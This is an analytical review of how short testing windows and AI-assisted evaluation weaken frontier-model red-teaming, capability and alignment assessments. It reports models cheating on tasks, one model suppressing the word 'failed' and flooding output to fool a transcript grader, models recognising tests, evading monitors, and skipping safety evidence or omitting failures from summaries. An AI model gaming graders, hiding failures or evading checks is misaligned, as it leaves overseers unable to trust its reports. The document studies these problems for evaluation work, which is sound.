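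The way testers record their work can hide the same gap. Ahmad and colleagues describe reports built from prompts and the model's responses, each with a category and a risk level. This format suits failures that testers have found. Unless testers also list what they tried without success and what they had no time to try, readers of a short report can't tell how thorough the search was. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed research and industry practice and warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

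### Dangers that testers found late

GPT-4 is the best-known example of a late discovery. Testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month testing period, according to an account in the Financial Times story about OpenAI's shrinking test times, which Windows Central repeats in *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. If so, testers with only one week might well have missed them.

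But the account comes from one unnamed person and doesn't identify the capabilities or explain why they took two months to find. Finding them may have taken two months of work, or the right expert may have joined in the seventh week. One expert, Kahn, who examined military and security risks, spent only about 10 hours directly testing the model during the campaign, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023).

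White, another member of the GPT-4 red team, told the Financial Times (2023) about an alarming result involving chemical weapons. White had connected the model to outside sources of information, so part of the danger came from a combination of tools that a tester had to assemble first. A team with a few days might test only the model it was given. OpenAI learned of the red team's findings early enough to act on them before release.

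Claude Opus 4.8 is a more recent and better documented case. The coding tests used an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The standard version found no successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger attacker on older Claude models instead of reporting a clean result. With Opus 4.8's extra safeguards off, the new attacker succeeded in 23 of the 40 test scenarios within 200 attempts, though it had trained on those same scenarios and may do less well on unfamiliar ones. Anthropic warned in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

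A quick retest can be just as misleading. In tests where Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, turning on the safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attack from 7.1% to 5.1%. But after 200 attempts, the attacker had broken 8 of 14 test cases with the safeguards on and 7 with them off. The one-case difference is too small to show that the safeguards did harm, but a team with time for only one attempt per case would have seen the improvement and missed that it disappeared with repeated attempts.

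### The strain on red-teamers

Some red-teamers spend their days producing violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that thinking like an adversary and handling such content can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive. Any resulting distress may reduce the number and variety of attacks a team tries, just as a shorter window does.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on how the work affects people, so most of its argument relies on studies of content moderators, who review harmful posts for social media companies. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and symptoms can last long after the job ends. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that moderators look at material other people made, while red-teamers play a role and create it with the model. Many people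 in both groups are not full-time employees, which can make it harder to get mental health care.

The comparison fits a tester who role-plays an abuser much better than one who looks for software bugs. Nobody has shown that shorter windows make the distress worse, but they could by making it harder to take a break. Bullwinkel and colleagues say red teams need procedures that let people step away from disturbing material when necessary. A tester with three days left and two categories still to cover may be reluctant to use those procedures.

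### What automated attacks can and cannot replace

OpenAI responded to complaints about shorter testing windows by saying that automation had made testing more efficient. The number of attempts a program can make partly supports this claim. A program that makes 30,000 attempts overnight can expose failures that a person making 300 would almost certainly miss. Microsoft's red team says its automated toolkit, which can reword prompts, run several kinds of attack and score the responses, has helped it find serious weaknesses faster. OpenAI ran new rounds of automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra as well as checking the old jailbreaks.

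More attempts help less if they all resemble one another. Gray Swan's standard attacker could have run for another week against Anthropic's models without finding anything, and people had to recognise that the attacker might be the problem. The improved version discovered attacks by itself, so automation can produce new methods as well as repeat old ones. But people had chosen the 40 scenarios and decided what counted as a success, and a fixed goal doesn't direct an automated attacker toward kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.

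To find ideas of that sort, a developer can recruit more people instead of adding computing power. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers won prizes for attacking Opus 4.8 and other models, without being told which model they were attacking. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario on each model, so nobody could collect more prizes by rewording an attack that had already worked.

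Judging severity is also hard to automate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI models could reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team relied on human specialists. Models have improved a lot since that was written in January 2025, so AI graders may now handle many of those cases. Someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable and whether a particular failure should delay a launch. If automated testing finds 500 possible failures the night before the report is due, the specialists have more to judge in the same amount of time.

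## Testing for dangerous capabilities on a deadline

If a model solves a hard task without cheating, testers know it can do the task, but a failure may have causes other than a lack of ability. Much of the work in a capability evaluation is removing those other causes, and testers who run out of time leave some in place.

### Running out of hard tasks

To rule out a danger, evaluators need tasks that a model below the threshold would fail. These tasks take time to build, so a team with little time mostly uses the ones it already has.

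METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 on a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software tasks, to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit without first building harder ones. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The results fitted the existing trend, and the model sometimes misread subtle instructions or chose poor measures of success. METR added that a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

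For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for ten business days but ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This evidence covers far more than an outside team could test in that time, but any mistake in Anthropic's own testing could carry over into METR's assessment.

Anthropic was short of hard tasks too. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model passed the thresholds on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems, and the company decided to stop using that set. On a second set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the AI R&D-4 threshold (full automation of an entry-level researcher's job), and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, but it had come out less than three months earlier, which left little time to build a replacement. The problem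 has continued. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Elicitation and its shortcuts

Too little elicitation can greatly lower a model's score. One of Anthropic's tasks for Opus 4.6 was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation for an AI system. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the kernel 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best speedup was 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. A team with time for only the standard scaffold would have concluded that the model could do about 8 hours of expert work, when it could do more than 40.

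Other changes barely affect scores. When Anthropic told the model to use its tools more than 100 times and write its own tests first, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. Testers can't know which changes would make a large difference without trying them.

A team can also save time and money by limiting how much reasoning the model does. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% at maximum effort and 55.1% at low effort.

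Another shortcut is to run each task once. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will probably fail a single run, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30. Anthropic ran its automated research tasks 30 times each and usually reported the best score. Running each task once gives a fair estimate of how often a model succeeds across many tasks, but it can miss what an attacker could achieve by retrying.

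Some tests measure what people can do with a model's help, and their results depend on how much time the people get. In one series of trials, Anthropic asked biology experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored the protocols and counted critical failures, errors that would stop a protocol from working.

| Model the experts used | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
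|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results improve with more days, not with newer models. Anthropic acknowledged that the different time limits may explain some of the differences. Three trials can't separate the effect of the model from that of the extra days or of differences between the groups of experts. To rule out the dangerous capability, Anthropic required an average above 1.8 critical failures, and all three groups were well above that. But a real attacker would not have to stop after three days, and the trials can't show how far the average of 6.6 critical failures would fall in a month.

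### Broken tests and cheating

A fault in the test can also cause a low score. When Anthropic compared its models' results across the automated research tasks, it found grading failures, formatting problems in submissions, and answers that broke the rules. It argued that these had not changed its overall picture of Opus 4.6, because it had run each task 30 times, mostly reported the best result, and had not relied on these tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. Repetition protects against a fault that spoils an occasional run, but not against a grader that rejects a correct answer every time.

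The same comparison found errors in both directions. In two parts of a kernel test, Opus 4.6 used solutions that the instructions had forbidden, which could make it look more capable than it was. It also kept revising solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process, which made it look less capable. A team that looks only at scores would miss both problems. Anthropic's staff had first noticed the forbidden solutions while reading Opus 4.5 transcripts.

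OpenAI corrected its GPT-6 Astra system card weeks after the model's release in September 2026, because some scores had come from a misconfigured evaluation. The correction shows that a wrong score can remain in a company's published safety evidence until well after launch. It isn't evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, since people can misconfigure a test at any pace.

When a model cheats on a test, the result can be almost impossible to interpret. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures. When it discarded those attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR attributed this uncertainty to the cheating, not to a lack of time. But it thought the wording of a task could affect how often a model cheats, so testers with more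 time could reword the tasks and run them again.

Testers also have to consider whether a model is failing on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning during its evaluation. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A tester without access to the reasoning, or without a cooperative developer, couldn't have made the same checks no matter how much time it had.

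The table summarises which way each shortcut is likely to push the result.

| Shortcut | Likely effect on measured ability |
|---|---|
| Using a standard scaffold or low effort | Too low |
| Running each task once | Misses abilities that appear only occasionally |
| Testing only a version that refuses harmful requests | Too low |
| Leaving faulty tools in place | Too low |
| Leaving a faulty grader in place | Too low if it rejects right answers, too high if it accepts wrong ones |
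| Not reading failed runs | Too low, because fixable failures count as inability |
| Not reading successful runs | Too high, because cheating counts as ability |

Most shortcuts understate a model's ability because they leave an obstacle in its way. An evaluation overstates ability when the model gets credit it didn't earn, such as through cheating, a lenient grader or a leaked answer. Anthropic suspected that leaked answers explained part of Opus 4.6's 99.8% score on a 2025 school mathematics contest. As models get better at finding loopholes, a hurried evaluation may overstate ability more often than it used to.

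### What evaluators said they could not do

Evaluators have complained about short testing periods for years. In the time it had in 2024, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the capabilities of OpenAI's o1-preview. A little work on the scaffold had improved the model's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. In April 2025, METR said it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, and it expected more elicitation to raise the scores.

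*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes what outside evaluators can do in different amounts of time. In one to three weeks, they can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting to find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate a model's abilities. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do much of this and repeat tests often enough to get reliable statistics. Charnock and colleagues expect better access, including more time, to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

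They also see drawbacks to longer windows. The developer's staff have to supervise the evaluators for longer, and the release may slip. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that evaluators spend a month testing a version that differs too much from the one it releases. For example, METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November that dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. By then METR had published a broader study of Anthropic based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that instead.

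Charnock and colleagues based their analysis on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment. They also assumed a fixed number of evaluators, so in their analysis a longer window always means more hours of expert work. A developer could get more hours in the same window by inviting more evaluators, although some tasks, such as designing a new test and then fixing it after a trial run, are hard to split up.

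METR's experience supports much of their account, but it also shows the limits of adding a week or two. METR needed harder tasks for Mythos 5, and the best time to build those is between releases. More access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on far more internal information than an ordinary pre-release test, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions.

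Unusually, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It was testing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues goals its developer didn't intend) rather than its capabilities. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often said it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time. It therefore asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

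UK AISI did report findings after its three days with the same model, Opus 4.6. It saw no sabotage of safety research, but warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently outside a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when UK AISI showed the model pairs of conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model has mistaken a test for real use just because it doesn't mention being tested.

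Both responses are defensible. UK AISI gave Anthropic a narrow result to compare with its own findings, but readers might remember the result and forget the warnings. Apollo avoided that risk by declining to draw a conclusion from too little evidence, which left Anthropic with less outside evidence. Anthropic released the model ten days after Apollo received its second checkpoint.

A cautious finding can also end up supporting a claim the testers did not set out to check. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said the model was far from able to replace its researchers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. It added that external testing had produced findings consistent with this. METR (2026), which had tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify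 compliance with any specific threshold. The two statements don't contradict each other, but a hurried reader could easily take "consistent with" to mean "confirmed by".

### Judging a model close to the threshold

A rough measurement is enough when a model is far from dangerous. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes, nearly a fivefold range. That uncertainty mattered little because METR considered even the top of the range low-risk for the dangers it was assessing. If a model were near a threshold, an error within a range that wide could change whether it passes.

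Opus 4.6 was much closer to a threshold. Anthropic wrote that its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 was "more tenuous than for any previous model". It based the decision mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether three months of improvements to the model's scaffold and tools would probably be enough for Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher in their area.

Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that contradicted this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

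METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this count was wrong because one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR said the accurate result was 15 people who thought the threshold unlikely and one who had not answered.

The available answers were a bigger problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers both someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 45%. Even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" could not show that the chance was below the 1% bar in the earlier example. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

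METR also thought that the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level in question, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work. The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between jobs, but probably not all of it.

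Anthropic had other evidence for its conclusion. Employees' use of the model showed that Opus 4.6 had failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic also limited the consequences of being wrong. A model that reaches AI R&D-4 requires a certain level of security, which Anthropic already had in place, and a written case that the risks from the model pursuing its own goals are acceptably low. Anthropic wrote that case anyway and published it five days after the release. If the survey result was wrong, the company would still have met most of the requirements, though a few days late.

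### What time pressure could do to a staff survey

When Anthropic mentioned working under time pressure, it was referring to its testing software, not the survey, and there is no evidence that the 16 employees rushed their answers. But haste could affect a survey conducted just before a launch in several ways.

Participants may have had little experience with the model. METR especially doubted that anyone could judge how much a model they had barely used would improve with better elicitation, and recommended that Anthropic report how long participants had access.

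A hurried reader may also answer an easier question than the one asked. Some of the five who first gave worrying answers seem to have done this by judging the model against a lower threshold. Others could have made the opposite mistake, for instance by answering "unlikely" because the model couldn't do the job without improvements. Haste could therefore make answers either too worrying or too reassuring.

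Anthropic's follow-up could correct errors in only one of those directions. Contacting five people takes less time than contacting 16, and the five were a good place to start because their answers were inconsistent. But nobody appears to have questioned the 11 who said "unlikely", so any mistakes in their answers stayed in the count. If the company had contacted everyone, or a few people from each group, it could have learned whether the first answers were wrong mostly in one direction. METR added that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

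Time pressure could also make the survey's wording matter more. If Kruglanski and Freund's findings on anchoring and first impressions hold for AI researchers, a table about capabilities the company doesn't expect to see would influence a rushed respondent more than someone with an afternoon to think.

METR began its official review of this evidence on 6 March 2026, a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and finished it at the end of April. It agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said the company's published evidence was not enough to establish this. METR was persuaded partly by its own test results and partly by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evaluators could not have had the evidence from public use before the release.

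## Using AI tools to keep up with the schedule

A team short of time can hand much of an evaluation to AI tools, which can write test code, attack the model, grade transcripts and summarise the results. OpenAI pointed to this kind of automation when testers complained about shorter testing periods. But the tools produce a lot of output, and someone has to decide how much of it to check before the deadline.

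### More transcripts than anyone can read

For Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, staff generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts and inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. The assessment took more than a hundred hours of expert time. Reading 100,000 transcripts in 100 hours would leave 3.6 seconds for each, so Anthropic relied on Claude models to judge much of the material.

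AI models may also lose less accuracy than people do when time is short. In *The PERFORM Study*, a time limit lowered trainee doctors' accuracy on obstetrics and gynaecology questions from 73.2% to 49.6%. The AI models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

AI graders have their own weaknesses, though. Anthropic was using Claude models to grade another Claude model, so it tested whether they were lenient towards Claude's work. It gave the graders transcripts and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced the work. On a ten-point scale, Opus 4.7 gave up to 0.4 points more when told the work was Claude's, while Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. A weaker Claude model had actually written all the transcripts, so the test can't show whether a grader favours work it recognises as its own.

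A model can also exploit a grader's blind spots. In one case from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4.8, an AI grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the model's transcript and sent the model back to work if tests seemed to be failing. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script, decided the grader was wrong, and stopped writing the word "failed". It then produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the last 400 kilobytes. This grader was checking ordinary work, but a safety grader that reads only part of a transcript has the same weakness.

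### A model that helped to test itself

The clearest public account of AI tools and deadlines is a short section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure" in the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use this access to influence how its own abilities were measured. It also warned that while development timelines stay compressed, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

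Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thought its standard training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one.

This argument could be circular. Opus 4.6 had worked on the testing software, and a model able to tamper with the tests might also have hidden the evidence. Anthropic reported in the same document that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

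The objection has some force, but not all of Anthropic's evidence came from that software. UK AISI ran its own tests, people inside and outside the company tried the model in ordinary work, and researchers examined its internal workings. A model with hidden goals would have had to fool all of them. Anthropic's view of its training methods also doesn't depend on the tests of this model, although that view is a judgment and not a measurement.

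Both of Anthropic's reasons concern sabotage, but a model with no hidden goals can still write a grader that rejects correct answers, and a tester in a hurry can approve it. Anthropic had already found grading failures in its automated research tasks, so ordinary mistakes seem the more likely danger. The company said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but did not describe the mitigations in that section.

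The Opus 4.8 system card, published almost four months later, has no section on time pressure, but it describes an experimental check on the alignment assessment. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft was a fair summary. Mythos Preview reported no false statements but suggested several changes, including a clearer acknowledgment that no test specifically checked for a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

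A reviewer that can quickly search months of discussion helps a team facing a deadline, and this one was not the model under test. But Anthropic had asked it to compare the draft with what staff were saying, so it could easily miss an error that nobody had noticed. It was also prone to anchoring, and unless Anthropic told it not to, it found its own review of the previous system card and wrote a very similar one.

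### What deadlines do to people who get AI advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It can cause people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a dangerous response in a transcript that they left unread after an AI grader raised no concern. It can also cause them to accept a wrong answer, such as the grader's false report that the model had refused.

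The bias can be large even without a deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. An evaluator who checks ten of an AI grader's scores and finds no mistakes may likewise trust its other scores too readily.

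*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a deadline on 28 pathology staff, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

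| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| AI-assisted estimates in which a right judgment became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The researchers counted a judgment as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for genetic testing. The countdown made people rely more on the AI but did not change how often the AI led them to the wrong side of that cut-off. In those cases, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (28 points against 19). But with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance.

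The study also didn't have anyone repeat the task without AI. A person who estimates the same image twice may give one answer above 25% and one below, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), a fuller analysis of the same data, found that more experienced staff relied less on the AI and that people who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. It also notes that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown on each one. An evaluator with thousands of transcripts and a report due on Friday faces the same kind of pressure.

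In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without countdown timers on the screen. A best answer scored 1 point and a second-best answer 0.5.

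| | Average score, no timers | Average score, timers | Followed bad advice, no timers | Followed bad advice, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| AI advice shown at the start | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| AI advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes the second-best medicines. When the advice was on screen from the start, people under time pressure followed bad advice much more often. They still scored far higher than hurried people without AI, and took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. Asking for the person's own answer first seemed to reduce the problem, but added 14 seconds per puzzle.

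In the first experiment, with 159 people, timers did not significantly increase agreement with bad advice. Participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and they kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. If evaluators do the same, a team that gets used to approving AI output quickly during a launch week may keep doing so in quieter weeks.

### Trusting wrong advice or trusting all advice

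People may agree with bad advice more often because they have become worse at telling it from good advice, or because they accept more advice of any kind. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to count how often people accept and reject right advice, and how often they accept and reject wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does.

A checker who accepts more of an AI's grades, both right and wrong, can make fewer mistakes in total. Suppose an AI grades 1,000 transcripts and gets 50 wrong. An unhurried checker wrongly overrules 10% of the correct grades (95) and accepts 40% of the wrong ones (20), making 115 mistakes. A hurried checker overrules only 4% of the correct grades (38) but accepts 60% of the wrong ones (30), making 68. The hurried checker is more accurate overall but accepts 50% more of the AI's errors, which makes the evaluation less safe if those errors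 are mostly dangers that the AI missed.

Swaroop and colleagues reported how often people followed bad advice but not how often they followed good advice, so their results fit either explanation. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues points more towards people accepting more advice of both kinds. Staff gave the AI's estimates more weight under the countdown, but wrong advice overturned a right judgment in 7% of all AI-assisted estimates with or without it. The AI pulled people's estimates towards its own whether it was right or wrong, though less strongly when it was wrong.

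Time pressure can also make people rely less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, probably because keeping an existing answer takes no work. For an evaluator, the easy option is to keep whichever grade was recorded first, whether it is the AI's or their own.

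### Coding with AI against the clock

These experiments used small, repeated judgments. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to an evaluator repairing test software. They gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, and recorded their screens and keystrokes.

Padmakumar and colleagues then estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, and what fraction of them the tools had saved. If a developer took 60 steps and would have needed 100, the fraction is 0.4. The average was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with four hours. Developers with one hour reused the AI's output almost unchanged in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for those with four hours. Developers with one hour also rejected the output less often (16% against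 23%).

The score depends on an AI model, which identified the steps and generated a hypothetical version of the work done without AI. The result shows that hurried developers delegated more, but the researchers didn't plant errors in the tools' output, so it doesn't show whether those developers accepted more bad code. Developers who delegated more tended to do worse when asked how their own program worked, but the correlation was very weak (−0.15). It strengthened to −0.44 only after the researchers excluded about 11 developers who had delegated a lot and still understood their code, some of whom had been using the AI to learn.

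The two groups reported almost the same mental workload, so a manager who asks a hurried team whether it is coping may not learn that its members have started to accept more AI-written code.

Confidence may be no better as a warning sign. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians discussed difficult eye cases with an AI. They felt more confident and less burdened even when their answers went from correct to incorrect. Gonthier's students, who had no AI, became less sure as time pressure lowered their scores. An evaluator reading a fluent AI summary may not have that drop in confidence to warn them.

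AI advice may also discourage people from admitting they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong, and paying people for accuracy only partly reversed it. The participants weren't judging AI models for release, but "inconclusive" is sometimes the correct result of a short evaluation. Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 was valuable for that reason.

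### Whether AI evaluators cut corners

An AI evaluator doesn't get tired, but it may still skip a check that seems to use too many resources. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models to decide whether to deploy a system in fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and drug discovery. Each model could look at safety evidence first or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancellation earned nothing. In most scenarios, looking at the evidence deducted between 0 and 60 points.

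Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and OpenAI's older o3 in 48%. The models looked much more often when the possible harm was severe. For o3, the rate rose from 15% for negligible harm to 89% for high harm.

Cost also had a large effect. In a follow-up with 50 scenarios, all four models always looked at the evidence when it was free. When it cost 60 points, Opus 4.8 looked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 4.6 32% and o3 18%. Tafveez deliberately included scenarios in which models had skipped the evidence before, so these rates understate how often the models would look in general.

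Skipping an expensive check can be sensible. Suppose there is a problem with probability *p*, that deploying with a problem always leads to failure, and that looking at the evidence always reveals it. If looking costs *c* points, the expected scores are:

Deploying at once = 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p*

Looking first = 100(1 − *p*) − *c*

Looking first is better whenever *c* is less than 150*p*. At a 10% chance of a problem, the evidence is worth up to 15 points, so a model that only maximizes points should not give up 60 to see it. At 70%, the evidence is worth up to 105 points, and the model should always look.

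Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased how often the models checked by only 21 percentage points at most. Yet they explained nearly all their decisions in terms of expected value, and often cited the probability. An evaluator who asks an AI tool why it skipped a check may therefore get a reasonable explanation that has little to do with the actual cause.

Some models also avoided evidence that could stop the deployment. When looking at the evidence was free but created a duty to fix any problem found, which could delay or cancel the deployment, o3 looked 40% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 looked 90% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still always looked.

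The models in this study were responsible for deploying a system, not testing it, and they spent points rather than time. The closest equivalent in an evaluation is probably a limit on the compute a team will use on each transcript. A grader with a low limit could skip the long log file that shows how a model got its answer.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that newer models take fewer shortcuts. In one test, Anthropic gave models records of coding work that contained failures, such as failed tests, and asked them to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview, which reviewed Anthropic's alignment assessment. In another test, models had to trace a value through deliberately misleading code. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while Opus 4.7 got 25% of the problems wrong because it guessed instead of reading everything.

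Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations and says they predict less about long tasks, where such failures are most likely. It also published five examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers. Two involved skipping a check that would have taken little effort, and two involved making something up.

### When automation saves people time

Automation saves an evaluator time only if checking the output takes less time than doing the work. Suppose a person needs six minutes to read a transcript, so reading 200 takes 20 hours. If an AI system instead produces and grades 20,000 transcripts and flags 3% as worrying, people have 600 to read, which takes 60 hours. The evaluation now covers 100 times as many transcripts, but people have three times as much reading to do by the same date. The AI would have to flag no more than 1% to keep the reading within 20 hours.

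Someone also has to read some of the transcripts that the AI didn't flag, or the team can't know what the AI missed. If a person reads 300 of these at random and finds no problems, then probably fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain one, by the same arithmetic as for a clean red-teaming result. But reading them takes another 30 hours, and there could still be almost 200 missed problems among the rest.

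A team can do much of its grader testing before the evaluation window opens, using transcripts from earlier models that people have already read. The results carry over less well if the new model fails in unfamiliar ways. A grader can easily recognise when a model complies with requests that previous models refused, as SecureBio's early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra did, but cheating that a model hides is much harder to recognise.

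AI tools save the most time when their output can be checked quickly and exactly. For example, a tester can run an AI-written exploit and see whether it breaks into the target, without reading the code. An AI-written summary saves much less time if the only way to check it is to read everything it summarises. AI repairs to test software fall in between, because running the software shows whether it works but not whether it still measures the right thing.

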